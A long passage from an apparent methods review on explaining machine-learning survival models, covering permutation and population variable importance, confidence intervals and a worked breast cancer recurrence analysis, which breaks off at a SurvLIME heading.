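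Doctors choose doses based on the patient's health. They may give one tablet to patients with failing kidneys, who die sooner on any dose. If the data lack kidney function, the model associates one tablet with early death, and the counterfactual raises the dose to three tablets for the patients least able to tolerate them. Even if the data include kidney function, raising the dose would also change things the calculation holds fixed, such as blood pressure or side effects.

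The word "counterfactual" adds to the confusion because, in causal inference, it refers to what would have happened to the same person under another treatment, which a prediction model alone cannot show. A safer wording for the clinic is "the model predicts longer survival for similar patients who took three tablets", which avoids "because" and "would have".

### Checking an explanation

With SurvLIME or SurvNAM, the analyst should first plot the surrogate's survival curve for the patient on top of the black box's. If the forest predicts a five-year survival probability of 0.30 and the surrogate predicts 0.45, the coefficients explain a prediction that the forest did not make. The curves can match even when the effect of a predictor is wrong, as with age in the missing-intercept example. The analyst should therefore also change one predictor at a time by a realistic amount and check whether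 both curves move by about the same distance.

All of these methods usually involve random draws of artificial patients, orders of predictors, reference people or starting points for a search. Repeating the explanation with ten random seeds takes little effort. If the contribution of nodes stays between −0.24 and −0.26, there are enough draws. If age and tumour grade keep swapping ranks, the analyst needs more draws or should report that the order is unclear. Krzyziński and colleagues made a similar check against a reference sample of 10,000 simulated cases. The contributions correlated highly overall, but those of the predictor with a changing effect were hard to estimate. New seeds don't change the fitted forest, so the analyst should also refit it on bootstrap samples and explain the patient's prediction again.

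For SurvSHAP(t) and GradSHAP(t), the average prediction plus the contributions must equal the patient's prediction at every time. In the example, 0.70 − 0.15 − 0.25 = 0.30. A clear discrepancy suggests too few draws or a mix-up of outputs, such as comparing contributions to the cumulative hazard with a survival curve. A wrong division can still give the correct total, since assigning the whole −0.40 to age would also give 0.30. Changing the patient's record can expose such an error. Keeping her age at 78 and averaging the predictions over other patients' node counts raises her predicted survival from 0.30 to 0.60, so an explanation that gives nodes no contribution must be wrong.

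## Ranking predictors and attaching confidence intervals and tests

An importance measure scores each predictor by how much prediction accuracy depends on it across all patients. Statisticians have derived confidence intervals and tests for some of these scores, and confidence intervals for partial dependence curves. These intervals and tests provide some of the inference that a Cox model offers.

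### Importance as a loss of accuracy

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance together with random forests in 2001. The analyst measures the model's error, shuffles one predictor's values among the patients, recomputes the model's predictions, and records how much the error rises. The outcomes and the other predictors stay in place.

Suppose a shuffle gives the four patients from the background section these tumour sizes and predictions:

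| Patient | Real size (mm) | Shuffled size (mm) | Relapse-free at month 20, real size | Relapse-free at month 20, shuffled size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| B | 35 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| C | 18 | 42 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| D | 15 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Shuffling tumour size raises the Brier score at month 20 from 0.07 to 0.20, so its importance at that time is 0.13. The C-index falls from 0.75 to 0.25, an importance of 0.50. Another shuffle could give quite different numbers, so analysts average over several. They should also calculate importance on patients not used in training, or from out-of-bag predictions. Otherwise, a predictor that only helped the model fit noise will look important.

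Repeating the calculation at many times t gives a curve:

importance of predictor j at time t = Brier score at t with j shuffled − Brier score at t

This curve is easy to misread because a predictor's importance can peak in the middle of follow-up even when its hazard ratio is constant. In a correct Cox model with one predictor that divides patients into equal halves and has a hazard ratio of 2, the predictor's importance is half the squared difference in survival between the two groups. It is 0.004 when survival is 0.90 and 0.81, rises to 0.031 at 0.50 and 0.25, and falls to 0.013 at 0.20 and 0.04.

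The C-index summarises a model's ranking performance over the whole follow-up in one number. Analysts use the AUC at a chosen time to measure ranking performance that can vary over time. It is the probability that a person who has had the event by then received a higher predicted risk than a person who has not.

Two other methods measure what a predictor adds to the rest. Conditional importance shuffles a predictor's values only among patients whose other predictors are similar; for example, a premenopausal woman receives the age of another premenopausal woman. Leave-one-predictor-out importance refits the model without the predictor and compares the two models' errors. The analyst can calculate both with the Brier score at each time, or with the C-index.

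### Shuffling correlated predictors

Shuffling creates the same unrealistic records as a partial dependence plot, so a flexible model has to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch measured the effect on importance rankings in a simulated regression with ten predictors and 2,000 observations. Predictors x₁ to x₅ each had a coefficient of 1, and x₉ had a coefficient of 1.2. With independent predictors, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked the predictors correctly. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked these two above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and frequently above x₉. Linear regression still ranked all the predictors correctly.

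As with individual curves, a forest's predictions for records outside the data can change with the shuffled predictor even if that predictor has no effect of its own. The forest also splits more often on correlated predictors that both matter, because together they carry a stronger signal.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated this simulation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and calculated what conditional importance should be for a perfect model. The other rows of this table follow from formulas by Hooker and Mentch. All values are increases in mean squared error for x₁.

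| Measure, with a perfect model | x₁ and x₂ independent | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Conditional importance | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| Leaving x₁ out and refitting | 0.083 | 0.017 |

Shuffling x₁ measures how strongly the prediction formula depends on it, and that dependence does not change. Conditional importance and the score from leaving x₁ out both fall by four-fifths because x₂ now supplies most of the same information. Leaving x₁ out gives half the conditional importance because shuffled values add noise, whereas a model refitted without x₁ avoids it. Scores from different methods are therefore not comparable, even when they are all changes in the Brier score.

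To calculate conditional importance, Borgonovo and colleagues first use each predictor's ranks to convert it to a normal distribution. They then predict each converted predictor from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and convert the result to the original scale. The new records follow the real joint distribution if the converted predictors are jointly normal (a Gaussian copula). Yes-or-no predictors such as menopausal status do not fit this assumption well.

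The shuffling method made a large difference for a linear regression with pairwise interactions on the Boston house price data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the mean squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84, while restricted shuffling raised it by 0.72. Shapley values had the same problem. For example, the property tax rate contributed 448 to the prediction for a house with a predicted price of 6. The random forest was much less affected, probably because a forest averages observed outcomes and cannot predict a price outside their range. Survival probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so shuffling cannot raise an uncensored Brier score by more than 1, but it can still rank the predictors wrongly.

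When predictors are correlated, the analyst should also score them as a group. For example, if two laboratories measure the same protein, leaving out either measurement barely worsens the model's predictions, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the protein is irrelevant. The analyst can see what the protein contributes by leaving out both measurements together.

### Importance to one model and importance in the population

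A random forest might rely on one laboratory's measurement and hardly use the other's, and a forest trained on different patients might do the reverse. Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning*, call a predictor's importance to a given model extrinsic and its importance in the population intrinsic. Extrinsic importance suits an auditor checking which measurement a given forest uses, while a researcher deciding which tests to pay for needs intrinsic importance, which measures how much worse the best possible prediction would be without them.

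In 2019, Ishwaran and Lu published standard errors and confidence intervals for variable importance in random forests, including survival forests. Wolock and colleagues count these as inference on extrinsic importance. The intervals can show whether a forest's ranking is stable. But if correlation between predictors has inflated an importance score computed by shuffling, the interval surrounds the inflated value.

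### Confidence bands for partial dependence and importance

Molnar and colleagues treat a partial dependence curve as an estimate of a population curve. The target is the curve that the same calculation would give for the true regression function, averaged over the whole population. They define a target for permutation importance in the same way. The estimate can miss its target for three reasons:

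- **Bias:** The learning algorithm may be wrong on average, for example because it smooths away a real bend.
- **Variation between refitted models:** A model trained on another sample would give a different curve.
- **Sampling error:** The analyst averages the predictions over a limited number of people.

A band calculated from one fitted model covers only the sampling error, like the overly narrow forest intervals in the British breast cancer study. To include the variation between models, Molnar and colleagues refit the model repeatedly:

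1. Draw a random training set, for instance 63% of the people, and keep the rest for testing.
2. Fit the model on the training set, including any tuning.
3. Calculate the curve or the importance score on the test set.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 about 15 times.
5. Average the m results and calculate their standard deviation s, separately at each point of a curve.
6. Calculate the standard error as s × √(1/m + n_test/n_train), and use a t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom for the interval.

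The usual standard error of an average, s/√m, is too small here because the training sets share many people, which makes the refitted models more alike than models trained on new samples would be. The term n_test/n_train corrects for this overlap.

Suppose 15 refits give an average predicted five-year survival of 0.58 at a tumour size of 50 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The usual formula gives an interval of 0.58 ± 0.017. With 632 training and 368 test patients, the corrected interval is 0.58 ± 0.052, about three times as wide.

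Molnar and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the right value in a nonlinear simulation with 1,000 observations and bootstrap training sets.

| Interval for | Without correction | With correction | New data for every refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, random forest | 38% | 86% | 95% |
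| Partial dependence, linear model | 41% | 89% | 95% |
| Permutation importance, random forest | 41% | 89% | 95% |
| Permutation importance, linear model | 25% | 67% | 95% |

The correction helps a great deal but usually leaves the intervals somewhat too narrow. Using more than about 20 refits made coverage worse, because refitting cannot add information to the data. Bootstrap samples gave slightly better coverage than samples without repeats, but they can put copies of the same person on both sides of a split during tuning.

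The target value in this test was the learning algorithm's average result over many datasets, not the true population curve. If a forest consistently flattens a steep effect, the interval will be centred on the flattened curve. The average matches the true curve only if the algorithm is unbiased, which cannot be tested.

Refitting can also change a ranking. In data on 1,599 wines, alcohol and sulphates looked almost equally important for quality in a single forest. When the importance scores were averaged over 15 refits, alcohol was clearly more important, and their intervals did not overlap.

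#### Applying this to survival models

Molnar and colleagues developed this theory for regression and classification, and their simulations contained no censored outcomes. Part of it carries over to survival models. Survival at a fixed time is the average of a yes-or-no outcome, so a partial dependence curve for five-year survival has the same kind of population target. The theory for importance requires an error that can be calculated for each person separately. The Brier score meets this condition once the censoring weights are known, but the C-index does not because it compares pairs of people. The analyst also has to estimate the weights, which adds uncertainty that the formula above was not designed for. It is sensible to check the coverage of such intervals on simulated data with similar censoring before relying on them.

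#### Missing values

Filling in missing predictor values adds another source of error. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, removed 10 to 40% of the values from simulated regression data, filled the gaps in several ways and calculated intervals by refitting as above. Filling each gap once made the intervals too narrow, even with the correction, both for simple averages and for MissForest, a more sophisticated method based on random forests.

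Multiple imputation creates several completed datasets with different plausible values. The analyst repeats the whole procedure on each of them and combines the results with Rubin's rules. With M completed datasets, the total variance is

average variance within the datasets + (1 + 1/M) × variance between their estimates

In most settings, only multiple imputation came close to 95% coverage. Golchian and Wright used 10 imputations when 10% of values were missing and 40 when 40% were missing. With 15 refits per imputation, 40 imputations require training 600 models.

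Filling in missing values can distort importance estimates without raising prediction error much. When Golchian and Wright removed 40% of the values from the wine data and replaced them with averages, the mean squared error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the estimated importance of alcohol fell drastically.

### Population importance with censored data

Wolock and colleagues provide a method for intrinsic importance that was built for survival data. They start with a measure of predictive accuracy V, such as the AUC at two years or the negative Brier score, for which higher values are better. The importance of a group of predictors s is

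ψₛ = V(best prediction from all predictors) − V(best prediction without s)

Both terms refer to the best possible prediction rule in the population, so their definition does not depend on any particular forest or network. For the AUC and the Brier score at time τ, the best rule using all predictors is the true survival probability S(τ|x). The best rule without s averages S(τ|x) over people who share the remaining predictor values.

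#### Assumptions about censoring

The method requires independent censoring, so the full set of predictors must include everything that affects both dropout and the event. Everyone must also have some chance of remaining under observation until τ, which rules out a ten-year AUC if some group has at most six years of follow-up.

#### Correcting for errors in the survival model

The calculation needs estimates of two functions, the survival function S and the corresponding function for censoring, G(t|x), which is the probability of still being under observation at time t. Machine learning can estimate both, but flexible estimates converge slowly, and plugging the estimated S straight into the formula passes its errors on to the importance score.

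In a simplified example of the correction, ten women have the same predictor values. Two relapse in the first year, and four of the other eight leave the study at month 12. A model predicts that 25% of women who are relapse-free at month 12 will relapse in the second year, but two of the four who stay in the study relapse that year.

| Women | Number | Corrected value for "relapsed by month 24" |
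|---|---|---|
| Relapsed in the first year | 2 | 1 |
| Left at month 12 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Stayed and relapsed in the second year | 2 | 0.25 + (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.75 |
| Stayed and remained relapse-free | 2 | 0.25 + (0 − 0.25)/0.5 = −0.25 |

Each woman who left receives the model's prediction. Each woman who stayed receives the prediction plus the result of dividing her prediction error by 0.5, the chance of staying. The ten values average 0.60, the same as the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The model alone would give 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40.

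If the model had correctly predicted 50%, the errors would have cancelled, and the average would have been 0.60 even if the estimated chance of staying was wrong. Statisticians call an estimate doubly robust if only one of the two models has to be right. Wolock and colleagues apply the continuous-time version of this correction to the joint distribution of predictors and event times and calculate V from the result.

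The protection is limited because the best prediction rule must also be estimated correctly, and the confidence intervals require good estimates of both S and G. The simplest way to obtain the prediction rule is from the same survival model. When Wolock and colleagues deliberately misspecified that model in a simulation, only a version that estimated the rule with an additional, doubly robust regression remained accurate.

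#### The full calculation

1. Divide the people at random into, say, five groups.
2. Using four of the groups, estimate S and G, and from S the best prediction with all predictors.
3. Regress these predictions on the remaining predictors to get the best prediction without s.
4. In the fifth group, correct for censoring and calculate V for both predictions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until each group has served as the fifth, and average the differences in V.
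6. Calculate how much each person influences the estimate. The standard deviation of these influences, divided by √n, is the standard error.

Cross-fitting, which tests each model on people it has not seen, prevents an overfitted model from making the predictors look more useful than they are. Step 3 uses the full model's predictions instead of refitting to the observed times because, if a predictor in s affects censoring, a new survival model without it could violate the censoring assumption.

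No general formula gives the best prediction rule for the C-index, and for some distributions no best rule exists. Wolock and colleagues search for a rule by gradient boosting on a smoothed C-index. This worked well in their simulations, but they could not prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid.

#### Testing for zero importance

The standard error fails when s adds nothing, which is the case a test of no importance has to cover. The two best predictions are then identical, each person's influence on the difference is zero, and the normal approximation fails. Wolock and colleagues therefore estimate V with all predictors in one half of the people and V without s in the other half. The difference between these two independent estimates is approximately normal even if its true value is zero.

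Splitting the sample wastes information. Suppose each V has a standard error of 0.020 in the full sample, and their difference has a standard error of only 0.008 because both estimates use the same people. After splitting, the standard error of each V is 0.028, and that of the difference is 0.040, five times its full-sample value.

The p-value also depends on the random split. Wolock (2023), in *Nonparametric Methods for Integration of Survival Analysis and Machine Learning*, examines this variation with 10,000 repeats for a single predictor and proposes a way to combine several splits. Wolock and colleagues' 2023 paper uses ten splits and a rule that allows for correlated p-values. The combined p-value is twice the smaller of two numbers: ten times the lowest p-value, and 2.718 times the geometric mean of all ten. If every split gave p = 0.01, the combined p-value would be 0.054.

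The R package survML implements the method. Its guide, *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning*, explains that users can measure the loss from removing a predictor from the full set or the gain from adding it to a base set. They can also adjust for predictors that affect censoring without counting them as part of the prediction. The guide's text says sample splitting is on, but the first example, for age, turns it off and so returns no p-value. Anyone copying the code may want to check this setting.

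#### Simulations

In the main simulation, Wolock and colleagues generated 500 datasets at each of several sizes from 500 to 1,500 people, with 25 predictors and 50% censoring. Event times followed

ln T = 0.5x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂ − 0.1x₃x₄ + 0.1x₁x₅ + noise

and censoring depended on x₁ and x₂. The predictor x₆ had no effect of its own but had a correlation of 0.7 with x₁. The true importance, as a change in AUC at the median observed event time, was:

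| Predictors removed | x₁ and x₆ correlated | x₁ and x₆ independent |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₆ together | 0.116 | 0.117 |

The effect of x₁ on event times is the same in both columns, but its importance halves when x₆ can partly replace it.

With cross-fitting, the coverage of the intervals approached 95% as the samples grew, and the test falsely identified x₆ as important in about 5% of datasets. Without cross-fitting, intervals based on survival forests were far too narrow, and in some other settings they remained too narrow even with it. Combinations of several algorithms generally had less bias than forests. Coverage remained good at censoring rates from 30 to 70%, although the intervals became wider.

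Wolock and colleagues also compared their method with the shuffling method in the R package survex, using survival forests for both. One of the four predictors had no effect. When the predictors were independent, both methods became better at ranking it last as the datasets grew from 500 to 3,000 people. When it had a correlation of 0.9 with an important predictor, only their method improved with more data.

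### The HIV vaccine trial

HVTN 702 was an HIV vaccine trial in South Africa that enrolled 5,404 adults aged 18 to 35 and stopped early because the vaccine did not work. Researchers planning such trials want to recruit people at high risk of infection, so they need to know which questions and tests help identify them. Wolock and colleagues analysed the 5,384 participants who were HIV-negative at the start, combining the vaccine and placebo groups. About 5% received an HIV diagnosis during follow-up.

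The analysis measured how much each group of predictors added to a base model containing only geographic region, using the AUC at 18, 24 and 30 months and the C-index up to 30 months. It used five-fold cross-fitting and ten sample splits. By month 30, only about 13% of participants were still at risk and under observation, mostly because the trial had ended.

Sex assigned at birth was the most important predictor, and its p-values for the AUC were 0.005, 0.012 and 0.004 at the three times. Sexual health, sexual behaviour and age came next, and housing and body mass index came last. Among women, every predictor group had a small estimated importance and none was statistically significant. Among men, sexual behaviour ranked first, with p = 0.034 for the AUC at 18 months.

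A second analysis measured how much predictive performance fell when each group was removed from the full set of predictors. For men, removing sexual behaviour lowered the AUC at 18 months by about 0.1 and the C-index by about 0.15 (p = 0.010). These are large drops, since both measures run only from 0.5 for guessing to 1. But only 37 men received a diagnosis, and the second analysis alone involved 24 tests for men, covering six groups of predictors on four measures. A p-value of 0.010 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for these tests. The result supports continuing to ask men about sexual behaviour in future trials, but how much sexual behaviour contributes to prediction remains very uncertain.

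The results for sex illustrate how much statistical power the method loses. Women had 4.3 diagnoses per 100 person-years and men 1.3. With roughly 290 diagnoses in total, the difference between the log rates is nearly seven standard errors from zero, so a conventional test would give a p-value far below 0.001. The importance test addresses a different question and avoids a parametric model, but it gave only moderately strong evidence for a threefold difference in risk. In a smaller study, a non-significant importance score would be weak evidence that a predictor is unimportant.

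### Direction and causation

None of these scores shows whether a predictor raises or lowers risk. The trial analysis, for example, ranks sexual behaviour as a group of about ten questions but doesn't show which answers go with higher risk. A treatment that helps early and harms later can be important at both times, but its curve of importance over time will not show the reversal. To see the direction of an effect, a reader also needs an effect curve or a table of predictions.

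Importance also depends on how common a predictor is. Suppose a treatment halves the risk of a rare event. If half the patients receive it, treatment status as the only predictor gives an AUC of about 0.58, counting ties as half. If 5% receive it, the AUC is about 0.51 even though each treated patient benefits equally, so a low rank is not a reason to stop a treatment.

A predictor's importance is not its causal effect either, even when the confidence interval is valid. In the example of patients with advanced cancer, opioid use may predict death well if the data lack a pain score but add nothing once the score is included, although the effect of opioids on survival is the same in both cases.

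## A worked analysis of breast cancer recurrence

In their 2024 review, Langbein and colleagues fitted a Cox model and a random survival forest to data from a German breast cancer trial and explained both models with many of the methods described above. Other researchers have analysed the same patients with Cox models since the 1990s, so readers can check most of the plots against a published estimate.

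### The patients and their follow-up

Between 1984 and 1989, the German Breast Cancer Study Group recruited 720 women whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The trial compared three cycles of chemotherapy with six, and tested whether adding two years of tamoxifen, a hormone therapy, delayed recurrence. During a median follow-up of nearly five years, 299 of the 686 women with complete data had an event, defined as a recurrence, a new tumour or death, whichever came first.

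| Predictor | Values |
|---|---|
| Hormone therapy | Yes 246, no 440 |
| Age | 21 to 80 years, median 53 |
| Menopausal status | Premenopausal 290, postmenopausal 396 |
| Tumour size | 3 to 120 mm, median 25 |
| Tumour grade | I 81, II 444, III 161 |
| Positive lymph nodes | 1 to 51, median 3 |
| Progesterone receptor in the tumour | 0 to 2,380 fmol, median 33 |
| Oestrogen receptor in the tumour | 0 to 1,144 fmol, median 36 |

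About two-thirds of the women agreed to randomisation. For the rest, the woman or her doctor chose the treatment. In *Modelling the effects of standard prognostic factors in node-positive breast cancer*, Sauerbrei, Royston and colleagues (1999) report that the trial stopped randomising premenopausal women to tamoxifen in December 1986, and that age and menopausal status strongly influenced who received the drug. The public dataset does not show who was randomised, according to León and Anderson's *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026), or the number of chemotherapy cycles, according to *Asymptotic theory of rerandomization for survival analysis* (2026).

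The data become sparse quite early in follow-up. *Direct Learning of Treatment-Benefit Rankings for Restricted Mean Survival Time* (2026) reports 333 women still at risk after three years, 136 with hormone therapy and 197 without. The plots by Langbein and colleagues run to day 2,600, more than seven years, and most use only the women in the test set.

The women who remain in follow-up are not a random selection either. *Robust Decision Curve Analysis for Survival Risk Prediction Models* (2026) fitted a Cox model to the censoring times and found that premenopausal women on hormone therapy left follow-up at about half the rate of other premenopausal women (hazard ratio 0.53, interval 0.36 to 0.76). Among postmenopausal women, therapy made almost no difference. The protocol change is a likely reason, because premenopausal women who received tamoxifen would mostly have joined early and so could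 be followed for longer.

### Does the forest predict better?

Langbein and colleagues split the data once into a training set and a test set, and obtained these scores on the test set:

| Measure | Cox model | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Brier score (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.156 |
| C-index | 0.716 | 0.740 |
| Integrated AUC | 0.651 | 0.664 |

The forest does slightly better on all three measures. It correctly ranks about 24 more comparable pairs per thousand, and its Brier score is 2.5% lower. The three results come from the same test patients, so they are not independent evidence that the forest is better. If the test set held a third of the women, it contained about 100 events, and a C-index based on 100 events has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The difference between two models tested on the same women has a smaller standard error, but a different random split could easily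 shrink or reverse the difference.

The Cox model was also a weak baseline because it assumed a straight-line effect for every numerical predictor. Sauerbrei and colleagues had shown 25 years earlier that this assumption is wrong for these patients. They fitted Cox models with fractional polynomials, which are curves built from powers of a predictor. With a straight line, age had no detectable effect (p = 0.93), but a curve fitted far better (p < 0.001). In their final model, a woman of 30 has 2.3 times the hazard of a woman of 50 with the same grade, nodes and receptor level.

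The straight line also misrepresents the effect of lymph nodes. Between 2 and 10 nodes, the hazard rises by a factor of 2.6 in the curved model but only 1.5 in the linear one. Between 30 and 51 nodes, it barely changes in the curved model but triples in the linear one. The p-values for the curves are somewhat too small because Sauerbrei and colleagues chose the shapes using the same data. Even so, a Cox model with these curves might close much of the gap to the forest while keeping its coefficients and standard errors.

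The forest predicted slightly better than a linear Cox model on one split of the data, which is a reason to compare it with a better Cox model over repeated splits. These scores are not a good reason to replace the Cox model, and they don't show that recurrence depends on effects that only a forest can capture.

### Which predictors matter, and when

Langbein and colleagues used the Brier score to calculate permutation importance over time on the test set. Lymph nodes and progesterone receptor were the two most important features in both models. Lymph nodes were clearly more important than progesterone receptor in the forest from about day 500 to day 2,200, but the two were about equal in the Cox model until day 2,000. Grade, hormone therapy and age were of middling importance in the Cox model, while age and hormone therapy ranked third and fourth in the forest. Oestrogen receptor, tumour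 size and menopausal status contributed little to either model, and shuffling tumour size or menopausal status slightly improved the Cox model's Brier score.

Before day 500, every importance value is close to zero. Neither model yet predicts better than a Kaplan–Meier curve that ignores all predictors, so they have hardly any accuracy to lose. After day 2,000, progesterone receptor overtakes lymph nodes in importance, first in the Cox model and then in the forest. Langbein and colleagues caution against concluding that receptor level determines late recurrences, because so few patients and events remain.

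They also averaged the absolute SurvSHAP(t) contributions over the test set. Lymph node count had the largest average at almost every time and progesterone receptor the second largest, which agrees with the shuffling results. The individual contributions show that low node counts raised predicted survival and high counts lowered it. Averaged over time, these contributions ranged from about −0.2 to 0.1.

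Lymph nodes and progesterone receptor are credible as the leading pair because both also stayed in every final Cox model that Sauerbrei and colleagues fitted. A Cox model also provides a hazard ratio, which no importance score does. In *Which patients to sample in clinical cohort studies*, Edelmann, Ohneberg and colleagues (2020) estimated a hazard ratio of 0.53 (interval 0.41 to 0.69) for women with a progesterone receptor level of at least 20 fmol compared with women below that level, after adjusting for treatment and other predictors.

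The lower ranks are less certain. Age was in the middle group for the linear Cox model, although Sauerbrei and colleagues found almost no linear effect of age. Chance in a single test set could explain this, as could the correlation between age and menopausal status, which makes shuffling unreliable. Refitting both models on other splits would show whether the order is stable.

The importance plots indicate that both models rely mainly on lymph nodes and progesterone receptor between about 500 and 2,000 days. This does not mean that oestrogen receptor level is unrelated to recurrence, since it predicted recurrence on its own in the analysis by Sauerbrei and colleagues. It may add little to a model that already includes progesterone receptor.

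### The curves for hormone therapy

Langbein and colleagues drew centred individual curves for 100 randomly chosen test patients, using no hormone therapy as the reference, and a partial dependence curve for the whole test set. In both models, changing the records from no therapy to therapy raises the average predicted probability of recurrence-free survival, by an amount that grows over time to about 0.1.

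For comparison, León and Anderson report a Cox hazard ratio of 0.695 for hormone therapy in the same 686 women, with a 95% interval from 0.544 to 0.888. Since S becomes S^0.695 with therapy, the gain in survival depends on where a woman starts:

| Survival without therapy | Survival with therapy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

A constant hazard ratio alone can therefore explain the size of the gain, its growth over time and the spread between patients. Langbein and colleagues interpret the spread of the individual curves in both models as a sign of low to moderate interaction between hormone therapy and other predictors. But their Cox model had no interaction terms, so its spread must come from the survival scale, and some of the forest's spread probably does too. The widening gap is equally weak evidence that tamoxifen works better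 in later years, especially because the gap is widest when the fewest women remain.

The curves also have no interval. The Cox interval excludes 1, but it accounts only for chance, not for how women came to receive tamoxifen. The original 1994 trial report, *Randomized 2 x 2 trial evaluating hormonal treatment*, analysed only the 473 randomised women and found a relative risk of 0.75 (interval 0.54 to 1.04, p = 0.08). This estimate is compatible with the Cox estimate, but the evidence from randomisation alone was not conclusive.

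Adjusting for the recorded predictors changes little. *From Hazard Functions to Language Space* (2026) reports a 33% lower hazard with hormone therapy in a Cox model that includes them in grouped form. Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) calculates how strongly an unmeasured predictor would have to influence treatment choice to cast doubt on the benefit. Leaving out tumour size changes the estimated odds of treatment by a factor of up to 2.05. If an unmeasured predictor had that much influence, it would be impossible to tell from the data whether tamoxifen helped or harmed. This is a worst-case calculation. The forest's curves could not have established that tamoxifen works, although other trials have shown that it does.

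For otherwise identical records, both models predict recurrence-free survival up to about 10 percentage points higher with hormone therapy. This is a difference between predictions rather than a causal effect, so it does not show that the therapy prevents a recurrence in one of every ten women treated.

### Weak interactions

Langbein and colleagues calculated Friedman's H-statistic for the forest to measure how strongly hormone therapy and lymph nodes each interacted with every other predictor. The values were low overall. Hormone therapy interacted most with tumour size before day 500, with oestrogen receptor between days 500 and 1,200, and with tumour size and progesterone receptor later. The only consistent interaction for lymph nodes was a moderate one with age.

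The early and late values of H deserve little attention. Before day 500, most women are still free of the event and predictions differ little, so H divides one small number by another and noise can look like an interaction. Late values depend on the few women who remain. The interaction between nodes and age lasts longer, but it may come partly from the survival scale, like the spread of the hormone therapy curves. Calculating H for the Cox model would give a baseline.

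The interaction with oestrogen receptor is medically plausible because tamoxifen works by blocking that receptor. León and Anderson searched the same data for groups of women who do not benefit from hormone therapy. One search found 75 women with no measurable oestrogen receptor and a progesterone receptor level of at most 26. The hazard ratio for hormone therapy was 2.22 (interval 1.17 to 4.22) in this group, which suggests harm, and 0.61 in all the other women.

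When a search selects an estimate because it is extreme, the estimate is usually too extreme. After León and Anderson corrected for this, the ratio fell to 1.28, with a lower bound of 0.63, so a benefit remains possible. They also simulated trials with these patients in which therapy helped everyone equally. With its default settings, the search still reported a group without benefit in 43% of the simulated trials. A stricter setting lowered this to 7%, and the group of 75 women barely met the stricter requirement.

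This group makes up 11% of the patients. H measures an interaction relative to the total effect of both predictors across all patients, so it may stay low even if the treatment effect reverses in so small a group. We can conclude from the H-statistics that the forest's predictions contain no strong interaction with hormone therapy across the whole test set, but not that hormone therapy works equally well whatever the tumour's receptor status.

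### Accumulated local effects for tumour size

Langbein and colleagues used accumulated local effects instead of partial dependence for tumour size, citing possible interactions. But accumulated local effects curves are also averages and can hide interactions just as easily. The better reason for using them is correlation, since women with larger tumours tend to have more positive nodes.

Both models predict lower recurrence-free survival for larger tumours, and the differences grow over time. Langbein and colleagues attribute this growth to the natural shape of the survival curve, which is correct for the Cox model and probably for much of the forest's effect. They also describe the Cox model's curves as straight and parallel because of proportional hazards, but the curves would be parallel only on the log cumulative hazard scale, not on the survival probability scale plotted here. The forest's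 curves bend, but without intervals readers cannot tell which bends would reappear in new data.

A quarter of the tumours were larger than 35 mm, and the curve from 35 to 120 mm, nearly three-quarters of the axis, depends on data from these few women. Even fewer of them remain at late times, so the right-hand end of the late curves is the least reliable part of the plot.

The slope is compatible with the importance plots, in which tumour size contributed almost nothing, because a predictor can change the predictions without making them more accurate. The Cox analyses by Sauerbrei and colleagues show a similar pattern. Tumour size strongly predicted recurrence when they adjusted only for hormone therapy (p < 0.001), but it dropped out of every final model that included nodes, grade and progesterone receptor.

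An analyst may conclude from these curves that both models predict somewhat lower survival for larger tumours when the other predictors stay the same, but not that measuring tumour size improves predictions for women whose node count is already known.

### Two patients

To explain individual predictions from the forest, Langbein and colleagues picked two women from the test set:

| | First patient | Second patient |
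|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Event on day 471 | Free of events when last seen on day 2,539 |
| Age | 80 | 47 |
| Menopausal status | Postmenopausal | Premenopausal |
| Hormone therapy | No | Yes |
| Positive lymph nodes | 30 | 2 |
| Progesterone receptor (fmol) | 0 | 264 |
| Oestrogen receptor (fmol) | 59 | 59 |
| Tumour size (mm) | 39 | 45 |
| Tumour grade | II | II |

#### SurvSHAP(t)

SurvSHAP(t) attributes the first patient's low predicted survival curve mainly to her 30 positive nodes, progesterone receptor level of zero and age. It attributes the second patient's above-average curve mainly to her two positive nodes, high progesterone receptor level, age and hormone therapy.

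These explanations are plausible, but the first patient would be difficult for any model. She is as old as anyone in the data, although the trial's guideline set an upper age limit of 65. Three-quarters of the women had seven nodes or fewer. The data include almost nobody like her, so the forest's prediction relies on women who are younger or have fewer nodes. Her early event fits the low prediction, but one outcome can't confirm a probability. For the second patient, any change in the order of the contributions after day 2,000 is probably not worth interpreting.

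The coefficients of the curved Cox model by Sauerbrei and colleagues explain the difference between the two women without an attribution method. Relative to the second patient, the first patient's nodes multiply her hazard by 4.5 (interval 3.2 to 6.3), her progesterone receptor level by 2.4 (1.7 to 3.4) and her age by 1.8. Together, these factors make her hazard about 20 times as high, before counting hormone therapy. The intervals don't account for the search for the best curves, and the factor for age is based on very few women near 80. Still, the Cox model identifies the same three predictors as SurvSHAP(t) does for the first patient and adds a measure of uncertainty for two of them.

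#### SurvLIME

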